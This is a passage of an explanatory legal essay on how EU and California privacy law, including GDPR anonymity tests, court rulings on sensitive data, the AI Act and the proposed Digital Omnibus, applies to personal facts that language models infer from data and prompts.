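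Taken literally, this would bar researchers from treating the finding that smoking causes cancer as anonymous. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the published study reveals something about Bob to anyone who knows he smokes. A milder reading would let a release change beliefs a little. For example, if an observer put Bob's cancer risk at 15%, the study could move that estimate only to between 13.5% and 16.5%. Under that reading, researchers could publish only findings close to what readers already believed.

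The regulators cannot have meant this, because one of their examples of anonymous data fails the literal test. A transport company reports that a route has 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays. Suppose you know that a colleague took the route once, on one of those days. With 260 Monday passengers for every 100 on Tuesday, the chance that your colleague travelled on Monday is 260 out of 360, or about 72%.

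Cohen, Altman and colleagues propose that regulators count only inferences that depend on a person's own record, and ignore those that follow from facts about the population. The same distinction underlies differential privacy, which coauthor Kobbi Nissim helped invent, though they say other methods could also meet the standard.

*Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, an earlier draft paper by Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer, describes a practical version. A tester predicts a person's sensitive attribute from the anonymised data, removes the person's record from the original data, anonymises what is left and predicts again. If the two predictions are similar, the inference came from data about the group. Acs and colleagues concede that inferences about groups can still do harm, so they want an ethics committee to review releases.

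In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, adopted much the same reading in guidelines that it opened for public consultation. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an inference counts against anonymity only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it concerns an identifiable person
- its use could affect that person's rights and interests
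- it relies on the data under review
- nobody could obtain it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

In one EDPB example, a bank learns from anonymised records which kinds of borrower tend to default, then infers that a new applicant is a high risk. The applicant was never in the records, so the inference does not stop the records from being anonymous. In another, a reader learns that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The general statement remains anonymous, but "Connor likes green" is personal data. Under the narrower reading, the GDPR therefore does not cover the data behind such an inference, but it still covers the conclusion.

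If nobody can trace how an inference arose, the EDPB suggests repeating it with data without the person's records. This counterfactual test is impractical for a large language model, but the guidelines also let an organisation show that general knowledge would have been enough to make the inference. For the comment about the hook turn, a guide to driving in Melbourne would be enough.

### Anonymous models

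The EDPB had already considered AI models in December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if it is very unlikely to reveal personal data about the people in its training data, whether someone examines its weights or asks it questions. Regulators should consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain that data. They can check how the developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood known attacks. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

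These conditions protect people whose data went into training. The EDPB recognised that developers often design models to make inferences about other people, but did not treat that ability as a reason to call a model personal data. It also cited the study by Staab and colleagues as evidence that people can infer information from models, but in that study the clues came from the prompt.

The opinion is less clear about someone who is in the training data and also gives clues in a prompt. Under one passage, regulators should check that no answer relates to people whose data the developer used for training. Suppose some of the commuter's old posts were in the training data but did not affect the model's answer of "Melbourne". On a literal reading, that answer would still count against the model. Under the 2026 draft it would not, because the model would have given the same answer without the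 posts.

The EDPB says that the GDPR still applies to personal data that an organisation processes while using an anonymous model. A company that submits the comment to profile an identifiable commuter therefore has to comply with the regulation, even if the model itself is exempt.

### Inferred facts as sensitive data

The GDPR bars organisations from using information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice decided, in case C-184/20, that this rule also covers information that reveals such a trait only indirectly.

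The case concerned the director of a publicly funded Lithuanian organisation, who had refused to file a declaration of private interests. An anti-corruption law required officials to publish part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A reader can usually deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

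Later rulings extended this protection to uncertain and mistaken inferences. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the organisation was trying to obtain it. The ban therefore also protects a straight man whom a company's software labels as gay. In 2024 the Court held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

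A shop that infers a woman's pregnancy from her purchases is therefore probably handling health data. The commuter does not get the same protection, because a home city is not on the list of sensitive subjects.

The law probably still protects the man whose public posts suggested that he was gay. One exception to that protection covers data that a person has manifestly made public, but the Court requires that the person intended to make the data public, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action. Someone who posts clues without realising what they reveal has hardly done that. This rule is close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that people do not waive their privacy by accident.

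C-184/20 raises a difficulty similar to that of the 2014 opinion. A capable model can find hints of health, religion or politics in much ordinary writing. If every text that contains such a hint is sensitive data, a company needs a special exception to run almost any email through a language model. The Court could limit the rule to organisations that set out to infer the trait, but that would conflict with its 2023 ruling that the aim does not matter. It could also require a stronger clue. A partner's name is close to conclusive, and the Court has not said how weak a hint can be.

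California's privacy law defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In March 2022 the state's attorney general advised that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those that the business generated itself or based on public records. A business can withhold trade secrets, such as its method of calculation, but must justify doing so.

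The purpose of an inference matters more in California than in the EU. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but this right does not apply if the business handles the information without aiming to infer anything about them. An amendment that took effect in 2025 adds that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. The amendment leaves unclear whether this includes a fact the system can only deduce from a user's prompt.

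### Access, correction and erasure

Many people want control over the information models produce about them, even when a particular answer does not bother them. PPC Land (2026) reports that 72% of the participants in Staufer and Morehouse's experiment with names would want language models to erase or correct such information, although they considered only 4% of the answers privacy violations.

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The copy would include a pregnancy score stored in a shop's database, but not a conclusion that a model could generate and that nobody has yet requested.

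The right to correction is also hard to apply to inferences. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy candidate, Peter Nowak, the Court of Justice held that exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, but that a candidate cannot use this right to change wrong answers. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. A shopper's 70% pregnancy score may be an accurate statistic about women who buy certain products, even if she is not pregnant. To have the shop correct its conclusion, she would have to tell it something about her body that she may have wanted to keep private.

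Two complaints by the Austrian campaign group noyb concern false statements that ChatGPT produced when given a person's name. The first, in 2024, was that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about him. The second, in 2025, was that ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of his children, in an answer that also contained correct details about his family and home town. No EU court appears to have decided what a provider must do about a correct fact that its model deduces from clues.

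Erasing an inferred fact can mean deleting the company's stored conclusion and the posts or purchase records that led to it. Unlearning cannot remove an inferred fact, so the company can address future deductions only by stopping the model from making or stating them.

This kind of erasure has a precedent in a 2014 Court of Justice ruling that Google had to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name, even if the linked newspaper page stayed online. PPC Land contrasts this with erasure from a language model, where the information is embedded in the weights instead of in an index of links. That difference matters for memorised facts, but the search engine is a better guide for inferred facts, because in both cases the company leaves the source alone and blocks the answer.

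But a block works only if the provider can tell whom a prompt is about. A provider can suppress answers about the woman's address whenever a prompt contains her name. The commuter wrote under a pseudonym, and someone may paste in the comment without the pseudonym. To recognise the comment, the provider would have to keep a copy of everything the commuter has written and compare each prompt with it, which would mean collecting more data about someone who had asked it to collect less. California's right to deletion has a further gap. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it does not cover inferences the business made itself.

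### Bans on making or using an inference

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids some inferences. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that sorts individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

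The first ban would apply to using a neural network like Kosinski's to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, but not to using a language model to infer it from someone's posts, because ordinary writing is not biometric data. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban on inferring emotions in the same way. An employer may not use software to detect anger in its staff's voices, but software that looks for anger in the wording of their emails falls outside the ban, though the GDPR still applies to it.

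The AI Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, whatever kind of data the prediction uses.

The GDPR also restricts some uses of inferences. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court ruled that people can demand an explanation of how an automated assessment used their data.

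Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt want the law to go further. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that EU law protects the data that people hand over much better than the conclusions that organisations draw. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, yet affect important decisions. Before making one, an organisation would have to show:

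- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
- that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference that they considered unreasonable.

A bank that wanted to predict defaults from applicants' social media posts might pass the third test and still fail the first. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit already takes this approach in one sector by barring lenders from using social network data to judge whether a borrower can repay. The shop's model might also be accurate, but the shop would have to explain why selling nappies justifies guessing that a customer is pregnant. A doctor could easily justify the same guess. Like contextual integrity, the proposal can therefore treat the same inference differently in two settings.

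It suits organisations that decide in advance to make a particular inference. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the provider does not know what users will ask it to infer. The provider could justify broad categories of use, but when a user pastes in a stranger's posts, the purpose that needs explaining is the user's.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs by changing the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws. A draft that leaked shortly before publication would have limited the extra protection for sensitive data to information that reveals a trait directly. That change would have undone the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission left it out of the final proposal.

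The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable way of identifying the person concerned. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

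The difference may be smaller than it sounds. In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB accepts, based on recent court rulings, that the same information can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. As that happens, more pseudonymous posts will count as personal data under the same definition.

The governments' position on AI would help companies more. The new Article 88bis would presume that a company processing personal data in the context of AI has a legitimate interest, which is one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using such data. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans with virtually no restrictions. noyb is a campaign group, and the rule would have limits: people would keep their right to object, and a legitimate interest alone does not permit the use of sensitive data. But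 for an ordinary fact such as the commuter's city, a company that used AI for profiling would start with a legal presumption in its favour.

The European Parliament also has to agree. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks there paused because the largest political group was split. The changes to the GDPR were still proposals in mid-November 2026.

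### Whom the rules bind

The table shows who must follow each rule, how a breach might be discovered, and whether the rule covers a private person who runs a model at home.

| Rule | Whom it binds | How a breach might come to light | Private user at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR test for anonymity | Organisations that hold or release data, and model developers | Regulators check documents and test results, or researchers identify someone | Usually exempt |
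| GDPR limits on sensitive data, and rights of access, correction and erasure | Whoever decides why and how to use the data | Access requests, complaints and leaks | Usually exempt |
| California's privacy law | Businesses with revenue above about $26 million a year, and those that trade heavily in personal data | Consumers' requests and state investigations | Not covered |
| AI Act bans | Suppliers of the forbidden systems, and organisations that use them | Complaints and inspections | Supplier covered, user exempt |
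| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | Organisations that make high-risk inferences | Regulators or the people affected challenge the justification | Not covered |

Most of these rules depend on somebody noticing the inference. A woman who receives a coupon for nappies may suspect that the shop has inferred something about her, but an applicant rejected by a landlord without explanation has no reason to suspect an inference. Access requests are one of the few ways to find out. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. The article also reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights. Even a full answer to an access request will omit an inference that a manager read on a screen and never saved.

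The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. It denied the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish woman who described her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Someone who infers a stranger's religion at home therefore has to comply with the GDPR if they publish the result. If they do it out of curiosity and tell nobody, they are probably exempt, though the camera ruling leaves room for argument because the stranger is outside the household.

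If that person uses a commercial chatbot, the provider still has duties under the GDPR, because the exemption does not cover companies that supply the means for household activities. With an open-weight model on a home computer, no company handles the prompt. The developer's duties mostly concern the training data, which may not include the commuter. The AI Act forbids supplying software made for one of the banned inferences, even for free, but a general language model is not made for that purpose.

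Laws against stalking, harassment and discrimination apply regardless of how someone obtained the information. They would cover a user who worked out the commuter's city and then turned up at the commuter's door. But they apply only after the inference has led to something another person can see.
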